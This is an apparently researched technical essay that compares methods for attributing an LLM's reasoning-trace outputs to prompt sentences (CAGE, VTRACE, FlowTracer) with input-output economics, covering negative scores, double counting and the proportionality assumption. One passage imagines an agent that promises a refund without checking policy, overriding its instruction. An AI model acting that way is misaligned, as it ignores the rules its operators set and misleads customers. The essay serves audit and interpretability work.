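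Walker and Ewetz didn't test this option, and their experiments give weak support for clipping itself. They compare the full method with a version that clips negative scores but doesn't normalise, and a version that does neither. In deletion tests on Qwen 3 8B, with deletion also supplying the direct scores, the three versions scored 0.186, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively, where lower is better. Nearly all of the loss came from dropping normalisation. Removing clipping did make a second metric noticeably worse on a larger model, from 0.205 to 0.254. With another source of direct scores, dropping normalisation slightly improved the results on the 8B model.

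Suppose r2's raw scores are 1 from p1, 4 from p2, 5 from r1 and −5 from a third prompt sentence, p3. Clipping restores the original shares of 0.1 for p1, 0.4 for p2 and 0.5 for r1, and it removes p3, although p3 influenced r2 as strongly as any other source did. If we instead divide each score by the sum of the absolute scores, 15, and keep its sign, the influences on y are 0.44 for p1, 0.36 for p2 and −0.20 for p3.

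In an audit, p3 could be an instruction that the model overrode. Suppose an agent is instructed to check the policy before promising a refund, but promises one without checking. The instruction made that promise less likely, so its direct score is negative. CAGE gives it zero, the same score as an irrelevant sentence.

Economists don't face this problem with ordinary sales, because a mine can't sell a steelworks a negative amount of coal. When the flows are estimated, however, it is an assumption that none are negative. In *NMF-FFB*, Satoh (2025) estimates a hidden Leontief inverse from data on topics such as air pollution and mortality, and requires every coefficient to be non-negative. Effects can then only accumulate, as Satoh notes, so the model can't show one factor counteracting another.

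Keeping the signs makes the results harder to interpret, however. If a prompt sentence discouraged an intermediate step, and that step discouraged the answer, multiplying the two links gives the prompt sentence a positive influence. This makes sense when the step is an internal feature, whose activation can go up or down, but less sense when the step is a sentence in the trace, which the model wrote despite the discouragement.

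Positive and negative paths from the same source can also cancel, so a sentence that strongly influenced the answer in both directions could have a total of zero. Keeping separate totals for each source's positive and negative paths avoids this. It takes one extra matrix inversion, because the sum over absolute values gives the two totals added together and the signed sum gives their difference. A simpler option is to leave CAGE unchanged and list the strongest negative direct scores next to its shares, so that an auditor could at least see which instructions the model had worked against.

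## When is the same contribution counted twice?

For 100 of final output, the chain in the five-node example has a gross output of 220, made up of 100 of y and 60 each of r1 and r2. The primary inputs supply only 100. The other 120 is value that r1 and r2 pass on, which the accounts count again at the next stage. Similarly, the four sales behind the $3.00 loaf came to $6.80.

The scores of r1 and r2 overlap for the same reason. Each carries 0.6 of the answer, but together they carry 0.9, because p2 supplies 0.1 directly and everything else goes through at least one of them. The link from r1 to r2 and on to y carries 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and both scores include it:

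0.6 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9

### Which scores we can add

A node's total score is the average number of times the random walk back from y visits it, so the scores of several nodes add up to the average number of visits to the whole group. If no path contains two nodes from the group, a walk can visit the group at most once, and the sum is the probability of a visit, which is the share of the answer that came through the group. If some path does contain two of them, every walk along it counts twice and the sum is larger than that share.

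Primary inputs always pass this test because a walk stops at the first one it reaches. Every walk reaches one, so their scores add up to exactly 1. The scores of all five nodes add up to 3.2. This total is the average number of nodes on a walk (counting y) and does not measure how the answer divides.

In this example, we can add only the scores of p1 and p2, because every other pair of nodes lies on a common path. In the ticket example, we can add the scores of the two subtotals, "$80" and "$20", if the model worked them out separately. If the "$20" depended slightly on the "$80", the sum is slightly too high.

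If a group fails the test, we can still find its combined share by stopping the walk at the first member it reaches. To do this, we set the rows of r1 and r2 in the share matrix to zero, which treats r1 and r2 as primary inputs, and invert again. The new y row has 0.3 for r1 and 0.6 for r2, which add up to the correct 0.9.

That calculation credits the shared 0.3 to r2, the step closer to the answer. We could instead credit it to r1, where the material entered the reasoning. Then r1 would get 0.6 and r2 would get 0.3. Both versions add up to 0.9, and we can't choose between them from the matrix alone.

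One practical advantage of crediting the earlier step is that the method extends to the whole trace. We multiply each generated node's score by the fraction of its input that comes directly from the prompt, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for r1, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for r2 and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for y. These add up to 1, so an auditor can use them to see where the prompt's material entered the trace.

### Goods that cross a border more than once

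Trade statistics have the same problem on a large scale. Customs officers record the full value of a good whenever it crosses a border, including the value of any parts that have crossed before. *Tracing Value-Added and Double Counting in Gross Exports* (Koopman, Wang and Wei, 2014) gives the example of dolls that sell in the United States for $1.5 million. American firms add $1 million of that value by making the hair, and five other countries add $100,000 each.

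If the five countries assemble their parts one after another and the Americans attach the hair at the end, recorded trade is $1.5 million. If the Americans export the hair first, and the partly assembled doll then passes through all five countries on its way back, recorded trade is $7.5 million. Each country adds the same value in both cases, and American consumers buy the same dolls.

Koopman and colleagues don't simply subtract the excess. They divide a country's gross exports into four kinds of value:

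- value that the country added and foreigners consume
- value that the country added, exported and then bought back for its own consumers
- value that foreigners added
- "pure double-counted" terms, which repeat value that the other categories already include.

The pure double-counted terms appear only if countries ship intermediates to each other in both directions.

The breakdown can reveal differences between countries that a net total would hide. In another example, the United States and China each export 70 units, of which 46.7 are value that the exporting country added and the other country consumes. The remaining 23.3 units in each total are the same American value, which goes to China and returns inside Chinese goods. Both countries count it as exports, although only American producers added it.

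A comment on the article proposed a simpler definition. Los, Timmer and de Vries (2016), in *Tracing Value-Added and Double Counting in Gross Exports*, use a method called hypothetical extraction. They compute a country's GDP from the input-output table, delete its exports from the table, and compute GDP again. The difference is the domestic value added in exports. With the notation used for the coal and steel economy, the calculation is

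value added in exports = v_rᵀ(I − C)⁻¹d − v_rᵀ(I − C\*)⁻¹d\*

Here v_r lists value added per dollar of output for the industries of country r and has zeros for all other industries. C\* and d\* are the coefficients and final demands with the exports set to zero. The formula can't count a dollar of GDP twice, however many borders it crossed, because GDP includes it only once. Los and Timmer (2018), in *Measuring Bilateral Exports of Value Added*, treat the difference as an upper limit on what the country would lose if its exports stopped, rather than a forecast, because firms and customers would find substitutes.

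### Why the answer depends on the boundary

Double counting is harder to define when we want a separate figure for each trading partner. Borin and Mancini (2019), in *Measuring What Matters in Global Value Chains and Value-Added Trade*, use a short chain to show why. Country A makes a part worth $1 and exports it to B. B adds $1 and sends the part back. A adds another $1 and sells the finished good to C for $3. A's exports come to $4, but A added only $2. We can divide that $2 between B and C in several ways:

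| What we count | A's value in exports to B | A's value in exports to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar the first time it leaves A | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Each dollar the last time it leaves A | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| Each dollar once per trading partner | $1 | $2 | $3 |

Borin and Mancini argue that none of these methods is correct for every purpose. What counts as double counting depends on the boundary, or "perimeter", that the economist draws, which should suit the question. To find out how much of its GDP a country exports, we draw the boundary around the country and count each dollar once. Counting at the first exit suits a study of how countries produce things together, and counting at the last exit suits a study of whose demand pays for them. To find out how much of A's GDP depends on its trade with C, we should instead draw the boundary around that one relationship and count all $2,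 even though $1 also went through B.

The remedy is again to set some links in the matrix to zero. For the country-wide boundary, Borin and Mancini delete all the links through which A supplies intermediates to other countries. For a single relationship, they delete only the links from A to that partner. The new inverse traces production back from the border and stops before crossing the same border again. Figures with the country-wide boundary add up across partners to the GDP that the country exports, but figures for separate relationships usually don't if goods travel back and forth.

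Los and Timmer prefer the separate figures anyway. In their example of a similar chain, a country adds 2 units of value, and its exports to its two partners contain 1 and 2 of those units. Another group of economists had proposed a measure that would reduce the 2 to 1 so that the figures add up to 2. Los and Timmer object that the country would lose both units if the final customer stopped buying.

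However, when applied to the input-output table they print, their formula gives 0.67 units for the exports that they say contain 1. The table treats the country as a single industry, where value added averages a third of output (2 units out of 6). But these exports come from the country's first stage of production, where value added is half of output. If we split the country into two industries, one for each stage, the formula gives 1. The result therefore depends on how finely the table divides the economy, even when the boundary is clear.

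Los and Timmer also call any allocation of value to gross flows "essentially arbitrary", because an input-output table adds up a year's sales without recording their order. This objection is weaker for a reasoning trace, where we always know which step came first. But the order doesn't determine whether we should credit the shared 0.3 to r1 or r2.

Ye and Miroudot report that economists haven't agreed on how to define double counting in exports either. The choice of definition makes little difference to some published figures. Los and Timmer found that adding up Germany's separate figures for 2014 overstated the value added in its exports by 1.8%, the most among the seven countries they list. For Australia and Brazil, which mainly export raw materials, the overstatement was 0.1%. We should expect a much larger overlap in a reasoning trace, where later steps constantly build on earlier ones.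 In the five-node example, adding the scores of r1 and r2 overstates their combined share by a third.

### Carbon footprints

Companies in the same supply chain count the same emissions in their carbon footprints. A corporate footprint can include the company's own emissions (scope 1), emissions from the energy it buys (scope 2), and emissions elsewhere in its supply chain (scope 3). Suppose the farm emits 500 grams of carbon dioxide per loaf, the mill 100, the bakery 300 and the shop 100. If each business adds its suppliers' emissions to its own, the four footprints are 500, 600, 900 and 1,000 grams. They add up to 3,000 grams, although the chain emitted 1,000.

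The International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Slicing the Economy to Identify Supply-Chain Impacts* describes double counting as a massive problem when corporate footprints are added together. Some prominent scientists have concluded that only consumer goods should have footprints. According to the article, the Leontief inverse already assumes that intermediate products have footprints, which counters one argument for this view, that such footprints are undefined. In the loaf example, 600 grams is a valid footprint for the flour, but adding it to the bread's footprint counts it twice, because the bread's footprint already includes it.

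One way to avoid double counting is to divide all emissions among final purchases. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Measuring Carbon Footprints* (Loomis, Cooper and Crutchfield, 2021) describes how researchers do this for regions of the world. For each industry, they use the total-requirements matrix to find the fraction of its output that directly or indirectly met each region's final demand. They then divide the industry's emissions in the same proportions.

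The coal and steel economy illustrates the method if we replace regions with two groups of final buyers. The mines produce 100, of which final purchases of coal require 1.064 × 40 = 42.6 and final purchases of steel require 0.319 × 180 = 57.4. If the mines emit 1,000 tonnes, final buyers of coal are responsible for 426 tonnes and final buyers of steel for 574. The fractions for each industry add up to 1, so the footprints of all the final buyers add up to total emissions. Loomis and colleagues point out that this relies on each industry selling the same product to everyone at the same price.

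The remedy assigns nothing to the steelworks, which may be in the best position to reduce emissions. *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* distinguishes two reasons for calculating a footprint: to find where best to invest in reductions, and to decide how much of the total each firm is accountable for. Overlapping figures do little harm if a bakery uses its footprint only to find out that most of its 900 grams come from the farm. They are a problem if a regulator charges every business for its footprint, because the four businesses would together pay for 3,000 grams.

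### Adding up several output tokens

CAGE has to deal with overlap whenever it explains more than one token or sentence, because Walker and Ewetz add the rows for all of them together. Each row assigns a total of 1 to the prompt, so the scores for two explained nodes add up to 2. In the five-node example, r2 takes 0.50 from each prompt sentence and y takes 0.54 and 0.46. The sums are:

| Explained output | p1 | p2 | Total | p1 as a fraction of the total |
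|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1 | 54% |
| r2 and y | 1.04 | 0.96 | 2 | 52% |
| r1, r2 and y | 1.84 | 1.16 | 3 | 61% |

If r2 matters only as a step toward y, the sum of 2 includes double counting. Of p1's 0.54 in the y row, 0.30 came through r2 and is already counted in the r2 row. The same is true of 0.30 of p2's 0.46. The answer, y, is the only final demand here, and its row already includes everything r2 contributed to it. Adding the r2 row counts that contribution again, just as adding the price of flour to the price of bread counts the flour twice.

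But r2 may also be part of what the user wanted. If a customer asks only for the total price of the tickets, the "$20" is just a step toward the "$100". If the customer asks for an itemised bill, the "$20" is also an output, and its sources matter whether or not the model used it again. Economists would treat this as two deliveries, as when a mill sells one bag of flour to a household and another to a bakery. Final demand and the value added behind it are then both 2.

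The mill comparison is imperfect because the mill has to produce both bags, while the model writes r2 once, both for the user to read and for itself to build on. To count the material in r2 only once, an auditor can use Borin and Mancini's approach and draw a boundary around r2 and y together. Deleting the link between them leaves y with 0.24 from p1 and 0.16 from p2. Adding the r2 row brings the totals to 0.74 from p1 and 0.66 from p2. These sum to 1.40, which is everything that entered the two sentences from outside.

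Whether or not the sum double counts, it gives every explained node the same weight. If the nodes are tokens, a 40-token sentence counts twenty times as much as a two-token answer. Walker and Ewetz criticise earlier methods for implicitly assuming that all intermediate tokens contribute equally, but CAGE's sum also gives each explained token one unit of credit. Dividing the result by its total, as they do in one of their tests, makes it add up to 1 but leaves the tokens equally weighted. An auditor could instead choose weights that add up to 1, which would play the role of final demand, a quantity economists take from sales figures. With a weight of 0.25 on r2 and 0.75 on y, p1 would get 0.53 and p2 0.47.

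The sum can mislead, as in the example where a model copies facts 2, 3 and 5 from its prompt. The second and third items on the model's list each copy one fact, but when CAGE explains them together, fact 3 gets a higher score than fact 5. Walker and Ewetz again attribute this to the model keeping track of what it had already used.

Invented shares can show how this happens. Suppose the item that copies fact 3 takes 0.8 from that fact and 0.2 from the first item on the list. The item that copies fact 5 takes 0.8 from that fact and 0.1 from each of the two earlier items. The rows are then:

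| | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Fact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item that copies fact 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Item that copies fact 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The user asked for a list, so each item is a separate output and adding the rows is legitimate. But fact 3 has the larger sum only because the model copied it earlier. If the order of the two facts were reversed and the shares stayed the same, fact 5 would have the larger sum. Someone who saw only the sums might conclude that fact 3 mattered more to the list, while the separate rows show that the model copied each fact once. Printing the rows would therefore be more informative than printing the sum, at least when there are only a few outputs to explain.

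### Scores that include whatever passes through a token

VTRACE's score, (1 + In) × Out, builds in some overlap on purpose, since Yuan and colleagues also credit a token for material it only relays. To see how much this adds, we can apply the formula to the exact shares in the five-node example, leaving out VTRACE's own scaling of the links:

| | In | Out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
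| p2 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| r1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| r2 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Total | | | 3.70 |

The total is well above 1 because each path adds its size to the score of every node on it before the answer. The path from p1 through r1 and r2 to y has a size of 0.24, and it adds 0.24 to each of the scores of p1, r1 and r2. Each path is therefore counted once per link. Paths that start at r1 or r2 also add to the total, although they carry material that came from the prompt.

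Leaving out the reasoning tokens doesn't solve the problem in VTRACE, because prompt tokens there have sources of their own. Suppose p1 is an image patch and p2 is a question word that takes half of its content from p1. Half of p2's 0.46 originates in the patch, so p1 is the source of 0.54 + 0.23 = 0.77 of the answer and p2 is the source of the remaining 0.23. The VTRACE formula gives 0.77 to p1 but 1.5 × 0.46 = 0.69 to p2. Rescaling these scores to add up to 1 would give p2 47% of the credit, about twice its share as a source.

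VTRACE can still use the scores to rank tokens by how much the response depends on them, which is what Yuan and colleagues designed them for. A question word that passes on a lot of evidence from the image may be important even if little of that evidence originated in the word. Comparing two tokens doesn't require their scores to have a meaningful total. But the ten highest-scoring tokens may be redundant, because several of them can carry the same evidence.

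The final adjustment between image and text doesn't turn the scores into shares either. If masking gives the image a quarter of the total, that quarter is a share. But a patch with a tenth of the image's score may not have supplied a tenth of that quarter, because some of its score may reflect evidence that came from other patches.

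## When do the shares follow the information that was passed on?

In the ticket example, suppose the model writes in one sentence that two adult tickets cost $80 and the child's ticket costs $20. Later it adds that the adults would pay $80 without the child. That remark uses only the adult subtotal. A method that treats each sentence as a single node would still credit part of the remark to the rule that children pay half, because that rule contributed to the earlier sentence.

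The method assumes that every use of an intermediate contains its sources in the same proportions, which economists call the proportionality assumption. Each step of the random walk back from the answer therefore depends only on the sentence the walk has reached, not on which later sentence it came from.

### One sentence with two readers

In the five-node example, r1 takes 0.8 from p1 and 0.2 from p2, and both r2 and y use it. Suppose r1 states two facts, one from each primary input, and r2 reads only the one from p2, while y reads both. The half of r2's input that comes from r1 then originates entirely in p2, so r2 takes 0.1 from p1 and 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 from p2. For the answer, this gives:

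share of p1 = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.30

share of p2 = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.70

The total-requirements matrix gives shares of 0.54 and 0.46, which are in the wrong order. The whole difference of 0.24 comes from the path p1 → r1 → r2 → y. On this path, p1 influenced r1, r1 influenced r2 and r2 influenced y, but nothing from p1 reached y along it.

Better estimates of the direct shares wouldn't help, since the direct shares are already correct. We can fix the result by splitting r1 into two nodes, r1a for the fact from p1 and r1b for the fact from p2:

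| | from p1 | from p2 | from r1a | from r1b | from r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r1b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

The usual calculation on this table gives 0.30 and 0.70. But the split has to separate the facts. If we cut r1 into two halves that each contained the same 80:20 mixture, we would get 0.54 and 0.46 again. Pooling r1a and r1b doesn't change the shares if they have the same sources, or if every reader uses them in the proportions given in r1's row.

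If we don't know what either reader took from r1, p1's share could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.66, because 0.60 of the answer passes through r1. A single sentence that mixes its sources can therefore leave the ranking of the prompt's parts undetermined.

### Why goods cause fewer problems than text

This can't happen in quite the same way with physical goods. For every 100 units of final output, r1 produces 60 units, 12 of which come from p2. The next stage, r2, buys 30 units from r1. They can't all be p2's material, because r1 has only 12 units of it.

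A firm that sold r2 30 units of pure p2 material and sold y 30 units of the 80:20 mixture would have to buy 24 units from p1 and 36 from p2. Its shares would be 0.4 and 0.6, and the usual calculation would then give the correct 0.30 and 0.70. A firm's purchases cover everything it sells, so its shares reflect what its customers took. But the shares of a sentence describe only how the model came to write it, and later text can reuse one small part of the sentence many times and ignore the rest.

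In an economy, the proportionality assumption can lead economists to assign an input to the wrong final product, but it can't change the total amount of that input in all final products. The assumption matters most when economists ask about one product or one group of buyers.

Mexican car exports show that different buyers can get different mixtures of inputs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas describes results from Alonso de Gortari's *Disentangling Global Value Chains* (2019), which uses Mexican customs data. American companies supply 74% of the foreign inputs in the cars that Mexico sells to the United States. If every buyer got the same mixture, the figure for cars sold to Germany would also be 74%. It is actually 18%, and Japanese, German and Polish companies supply the rest.

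An input-output table would assign both countries the average share. If 90% of the foreign inputs went into cars for the United States and 10% into cars for Germany (an invented split), the average would be about 68%. That is close to the true share for the United States but far from the true share for Germany, the smaller customer.

Flaaen, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *An Anatomy of U.S. Establishments’ Trade Linkages in Global Value Chains*, use two firms to show how pooled accounts can invent links. The first firm imports $100 of inputs from Mexico, produces $500 of goods and exports $150 of them to the United Kingdom. The second imports $100 from China, produces $1,000 and exports $300 to Germany. The value of imported inputs in these exports is:

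| | Firm records | Pooled accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico to United Kingdom | $30 | $10 |
| Mexico to Germany | $0 | $20 |
| China to United Kingdom | $0 | $10 |
| China to Germany | $30 | $20 |
| Total | $60 | $60 |

The total is correct, but all four flows are wrong, and two of them don't exist. Flaaen and colleagues call this "excess smoothing". They linked customs records to individual American factories for four years between 2002 and 2017. In several sectors, more than 10% of the possible pairs of source and destination countries had no factory connecting them, although pooled accounts would show a positive flow for every pair.

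They also found that factories often buy inputs from a country and sell their output back to it. All else equal, flows were 3.7 times higher when the source and the destination were the same country. Pooled accounts show this pattern much more weakly, because they spread each factory's inputs over every destination. (The study still makes the proportionality assumption within each factory, so the real pattern could be stronger or weaker.)

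The same smoothing can occur in a reasoning trace. When a sentence draws on several sources, each source gets some credit for everything the model later built on that sentence, so a prompt sentence that contributed nothing to the answer can have a positive share.

### Aggregation bias

Pooling can also distort a total that covers only some of the buyers. Bems and Kikkawa (2019), in *Measuring trade in value added with Firm-Level Data*, study this for exports. In their example, two firms in one sector each sell 100. The first imports 50 and exports 50, and the second imports 10 and exports 10. The sector as a whole spends 30% of its sales on imports, so the import content of its exports is 30% in pooled accounts. But most of the exports come from the firm that imports more. Calculating the import content for each firm and adding the results gives 0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 26 out of 60, or 43%.

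The pooled figure is 18 out of 60, so it is too low by 8. Bems and Kikkawa show that the error in the direct import content always equals

Σ (mₙ − m)(eₙ − e)yₙ

where yₙ is firm n's output, mₙ and eₙ are its imports and exports per unit of output, and m and e are the sector's averages. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 + (−0.2) × (−0.2) × 100 = 8. The formula is a weighted covariance, so the error disappears if importing and exporting are unrelated. The two firms in the example from Flaaen and colleagues both export 30% of their output, which is why that total was correct despite the wrong flows.

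Belgium requires firms to report how much they sell to each other, so Bems and Kikkawa could measure the error from pooling firms into sectors for a whole economy. From 2002 to 2014, a euro of Belgian exports contained 37 cents of imports on average. Pooling the firms into 56 sectors lowered the estimate to 35 cents. The gap between the two figures grew to 5 cents when they included goods that Belgium imports and exports again unchanged. For China, they estimate a gap of 17 percentage points.

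Making the tables more detailed, from 56 sectors to 250, removed only 5% of the error, and even 600 sectors removed only about half. As with r1, extra detail helps only if it separates parts with different sources and different users.

*Measuring trade in value added* tests a related assumption, which economists use when a country's tables don't distinguish imported inputs from domestic ones. Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia, Taiwan and Australia compile separate tables for the two, so their data can be used to check it. The assumption overstated the domestic value in these economies' exports, and the error grew when exports shifted from raw materials to manufactured goods. The error in Belgium was in the same direction.

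The evidence doesn't all show large errors. Dhyne, Kikkawa and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the share of imports in final consumption*, used the Belgian records to ask how much of what Belgians consume comes from abroad. Tracing inputs from firm to firm gave 58%. They then assumed that all firms buy from one common pool of domestic products, which gave 61%, and that they buy from a separate pool for each of 48 sectors, which gave 60%. (A national input-output table gave 50%, partly because such tables count only a retailer's margin and leave out the goods it resells.)

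The figures for individual firms changed more. Both simplifications made firms look more alike than they are, although the simplified figures still correlated at over 0.9 with the detailed ones. Even the detailed version assumes that each firm uses the same inputs for all its customers, so the study can't show what happens within a firm.

The average was therefore fairly robust, but individual figures moved toward the middle. Tracing one answer is like asking about one firm or one shipment of cars, so the accuracy of the national average is only mildly reassuring to an auditor.

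### Results that random links also produce

Input-output studies often find that regions with high emissions per dollar export "embodied" carbon to regions with low emissions per dollar. Loomis and colleagues wanted to know how much of this result comes from the trade data and how much from the method. They built a null model, which generates random data that keep some features of the real data but not the ones under study.

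The model generated 1,000 trade tables for 17 world regions and 16 industries. Each industry's mix of inputs stayed close to the real one, and each region spent roughly as much as it earned. The rest was random, including who traded with whom and how much each region imported. Loomis and colleagues then combined these tables with the real figures for carbon and labour per dollar.

Regions with high emissions per dollar still tended to be net exporters of carbon, and those with low emissions per dollar tended to be net importers. The rank correlation between a region's emissions per dollar and how often it was a net exporter was 0.68. The equivalent correlation for labour was 0.96.

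Two regions are enough to see why. Suppose each earns and spends 100, the first emits 90 tonnes and the second emits 10. If a quarter of each region's output ends up with buyers in the other, the first region's footprint is

0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70

It emits 90 and has a footprint of 70, so it is a net exporter of 20. If the fraction traded is t instead of a quarter, the footprint is 90 − 80t, which is below 90 for any amount of trade. It is a net exporter because emissions are unequal and trade is balanced, so we know this before looking at any trade data.

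The result also depends on the proportionality assumption. Suppose the first region's exports come from firms that emit nothing, while its polluting firms sell only at home. The first region's consumption then accounts for all 90 tonnes of its own emissions plus 2.5 tonnes from the second region, which makes it a net importer of emissions. Pooled accounts can't distinguish this case from the proportional one.

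Loomis and colleagues prove a more general version with Lorenz curves, which economists use to compare income distributions. The same matrix distributes both income and emissions among final buyers, and this mixing makes the two distributions more alike. Loomis and colleagues call the resulting pattern "eco-majorization", and found it in every random table for labour and in 72% of those for carbon. The pattern is likely when emissions per dollar differ greatly between regions and each region spends about what it earns. When they relaxed either condition, using an invented resource called "unobtainium", the sharp division between exporters and importers disappeared.

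They conclude that these methods are poor evidence for theories in which rich countries shift environmental burdens onto poor ones. That seems right about the direction of the flows, although a result can be true even if random data also produce it. If industries really sell the same product to everyone, the first region in the example does export carbon, but the trade data add little evidence for this.

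We can apply the same kind of test to a reasoning trace. Suppose a prompt has 10 sentences, the model writes 90 more and then an answer, and every generated sentence, including the answer, draws equally on all the sentences before it. This trace has no structure, but its sentences get very different scores. The first generated sentence gets 1/11, or about 0.09, and the last one before the answer gets 1/100, or 0.01.

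In general, the sentence in position k gets a score of 1/k, at least after the prompt, because a walk back from the answer that first lands at or before position k is equally likely to land on any of those k positions. So if the first reasoning step has the highest score, this may only reflect its position. An auditor could check this by shuffling each generated sentence's shares among the sentences before it, recomputing the scores, and repeating this a thousand times. The shuffling takes no further runs of the language model, and a real score that stands out from the shuffled ones is less likely to come from position alone.

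### Choosing the node

Proportionality is a safer assumption when later steps are less able to use one part of a node's information without the rest. Walker and Ewetz's CAGE mostly uses sentences as nodes, to save compute. They describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as an account of the model's internal computation.

The method works better on sentences that combine their sources into a single result than on sentences that list facts side by side. "Two adult tickets cost $80" has two sources in the prompt, the number of adults and the price of a ticket, but the model has multiplied them into one number, so a later step that uses the $80 depends on both. Summaries and restatements of the problem are harder to handle because a later step may use only some of the facts they list.

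Using tokens as nodes would separate the $80 from the $20 in such a sentence, but it would take more runs of the model. Deleting one piece of text and running the model again gives new probabilities for all the later text, so scoring 100 sentences takes about 100 runs, while scoring the 5,000 tokens in them takes about 5,000.

Sometimes the token scores already exist. When CAGE uses a base method that scores tokens, it averages the scores over each pair of sentences before summing the paths, which discards the information about which part of a sentence a later step used. Summing the paths first would keep that information without any extra runs. We could still report the results by sentence. In the five-node example, r1a scores 0.24 and r1b scores 0.36, which together give r1's 0.60. (Adding them is legitimate here because no path contains both.)

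Even a single token can carry two facts. Suppose the prompt asks for an answer in French, and the model writes "vingt" for the price of the child's ticket. The word comes partly from the child discount and partly from the language instruction. A later calculation uses only the number, while the choice of language for the next sentence uses only the fact that the text is in French. We can't separate the two facts by splitting the word further.

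At each layer, later tokens read the earlier token's internal vector, which can contain information from the preceding text as well as the word itself. A full stop has little meaning of its own, but its vector may hold several facts from the sentence it ends, and different attention heads can read different ones. FlowTracer's highest-flow tokens were largely like this, so a lot of credit may pass through the tokens for which proportionality is least plausible.

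Internal features, the nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs, avoid this problem. A feature's activation is a single number, and each later feature receives that number multiplied by a fixed weight. No later feature can take only the part that came from p1, so proportionality holds exactly within the frozen replacement model. If the model has one feature for the number twenty and another for French, the graph shows them as separate sources of "vingt".

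These graphs take much more computation, however, because each one explains how the model produced a single token. A 5,000-token trace would need up to 5,000 graphs. Mazur and colleagues report 40 minutes per graph for image models, and at that rate 5,000 graphs would take one chip about 139 days. Features also don't remove the problem entirely, because much of the influence in these graphs comes from error nodes. An error node combines everything the features at that point failed to capture, so it can mix facts as a sentence does.

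### Tracing with memory

We can also let the walk's next step depend on where it came from, instead of splitting the nodes. In the five-node example, a walk that reached r1 from r2 always goes to p2, and one that came directly from y goes to p1 with probability 0.8. This gives the correct shares of 0.30 and 0.70.

The direct shares don't contain these probabilities, so we would have to estimate what each reader took from each source through each intermediate. One hundred sentences give 161,700 such combinations, compared with 4,950 pairs. Walker and Ewetz list "higher-order propagation rules" as future work, but don't say whether these would have this kind of memory.

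We can also change r1's row to suit the output we want to explain. Of the 0.60 that passes from r1 to y, 0.24 comes from p1 and 0.36 from p2, so we replace r1's shares with 0.4 and 0.6. The usual calculation then gives the correct result for y, but it gives r2 shares of 0.3 and 0.7, when the true ones are 0.1 and 0.9. Each output therefore needs its own matrix, which is practical for an auditor who wants to explain one answer but a lot of work for one who wants to explain every step.

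FlashTrace does something similar with tokens. When it attributes the reasoning, it weights each reasoning token by the credit that token has just received. If y used the "$80" and ignored the "$20", the next hop mostly traces where the "$80" came from. This can separate facts in different tokens, but not two facts in the same token.

Gradient methods and relevance propagation can trace contributions in more detail, because they work with the individual numbers in a token's vector. Suppose the vector has two numbers, an 8 that came from p1 and a 2 that came from p2, and a later step uses only the second. A single set of shares for the token would credit p1 with 80% and p2 with 20%, whichever later step used it. A backward pass from the later step weights each number separately, here by 0 and 1, so it gives all the credit to p2.

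A backward pass preserves information about which part of a vector the answer used, but only until the pass ends. A pass from the "$100" treats the "$20" as given, so a recursive method has to start a new pass from the "$20" to find the child discount. If the method reduces the first pass's results for the "$20" to one score before starting the new pass, it discards that information.

An auditor doesn't need memory at every node, since the assumption can cause large errors only where a node has a high score and its sources differ. In the five-node example, checking r1 would take two extra runs of the model, one without the fact from p1 and one without the fact from p2. Each run gives new probabilities for r2 and y. If removing the first fact from r1 leaves the probability of r2 unchanged while removing the second lowers it, the auditor has good reason to split r1 before computing the shares.

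## How does a share differ from the effect of removing something?

Shares divide up the output that the model actually gave, so they always add up to 100%. A removal effect is how much the output changes when we delete or replace an input and rerun the model. It depends on what the model would have done without the original input, so removal effects can add up to more or less than 100%.

The farm's share of the $3.00 loaf is a sixth, or 50 cents, but the effect of losing the farm depends on whether the miller could buy wheat elsewhere. If the same wheat were available for 55 cents, the loaf would cost 5 cents more to make. If there were no other wheat, the baker couldn't make the loaf at all.

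### When the two agree

Shares and removal effects are equal in a linear system whose weights stay the same when an input disappears. To check this in the five-node example, give p1 and p2 a value of 1 each, and make every other node a weighted sum of its sources:

r1 = 0.8 p1 + 0.2 p2

r2 = 0.1 p1 + 0.4 p2 + 0.5 r1

y = 0.1 p2 + 0.3 r1 + 0.6 r2

With both inputs present, every node equals 1. If we set p1 to zero, r1 falls to 0.2, r2 to 0.5 and y to 0.46, so y drops by 0.54, which is p1's share. Removing p2 instead lowers y by 0.46, and removing r1 lowers it by 0.60, which is r1's entry in the total-requirements matrix.

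The agreement disappears if the remaining sources make up for the missing one. Suppose each node takes a weighted average of whatever sources it has left. Without p1, r1 takes everything from p2 and still equals 1, and r2 and y also still equal 1. Removing p1 then has no effect, although its share was 0.54. Attention works partly like this, because a head's weights always add up to 1 and masking a token moves its weight onto other tokens.

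Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, give a linear example in which a change in one variable raises an outcome by 10, of which 5 comes directly, 2 through one intermediate and 3 through another. They find each amount by multiplying the coefficients along its path. This method dates from 1918 and uses the same arithmetic as structural path analysis. Most of the methods they review agree in linear systems but give different results in nonlinear ones.

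### Needing both facts, or either one

To answer "$100" in the ticket example, the model needs both the adult price and the child discount. If deleting either makes the answer wrong, each has a removal effect of 100%, and the two effects add up to 200%.

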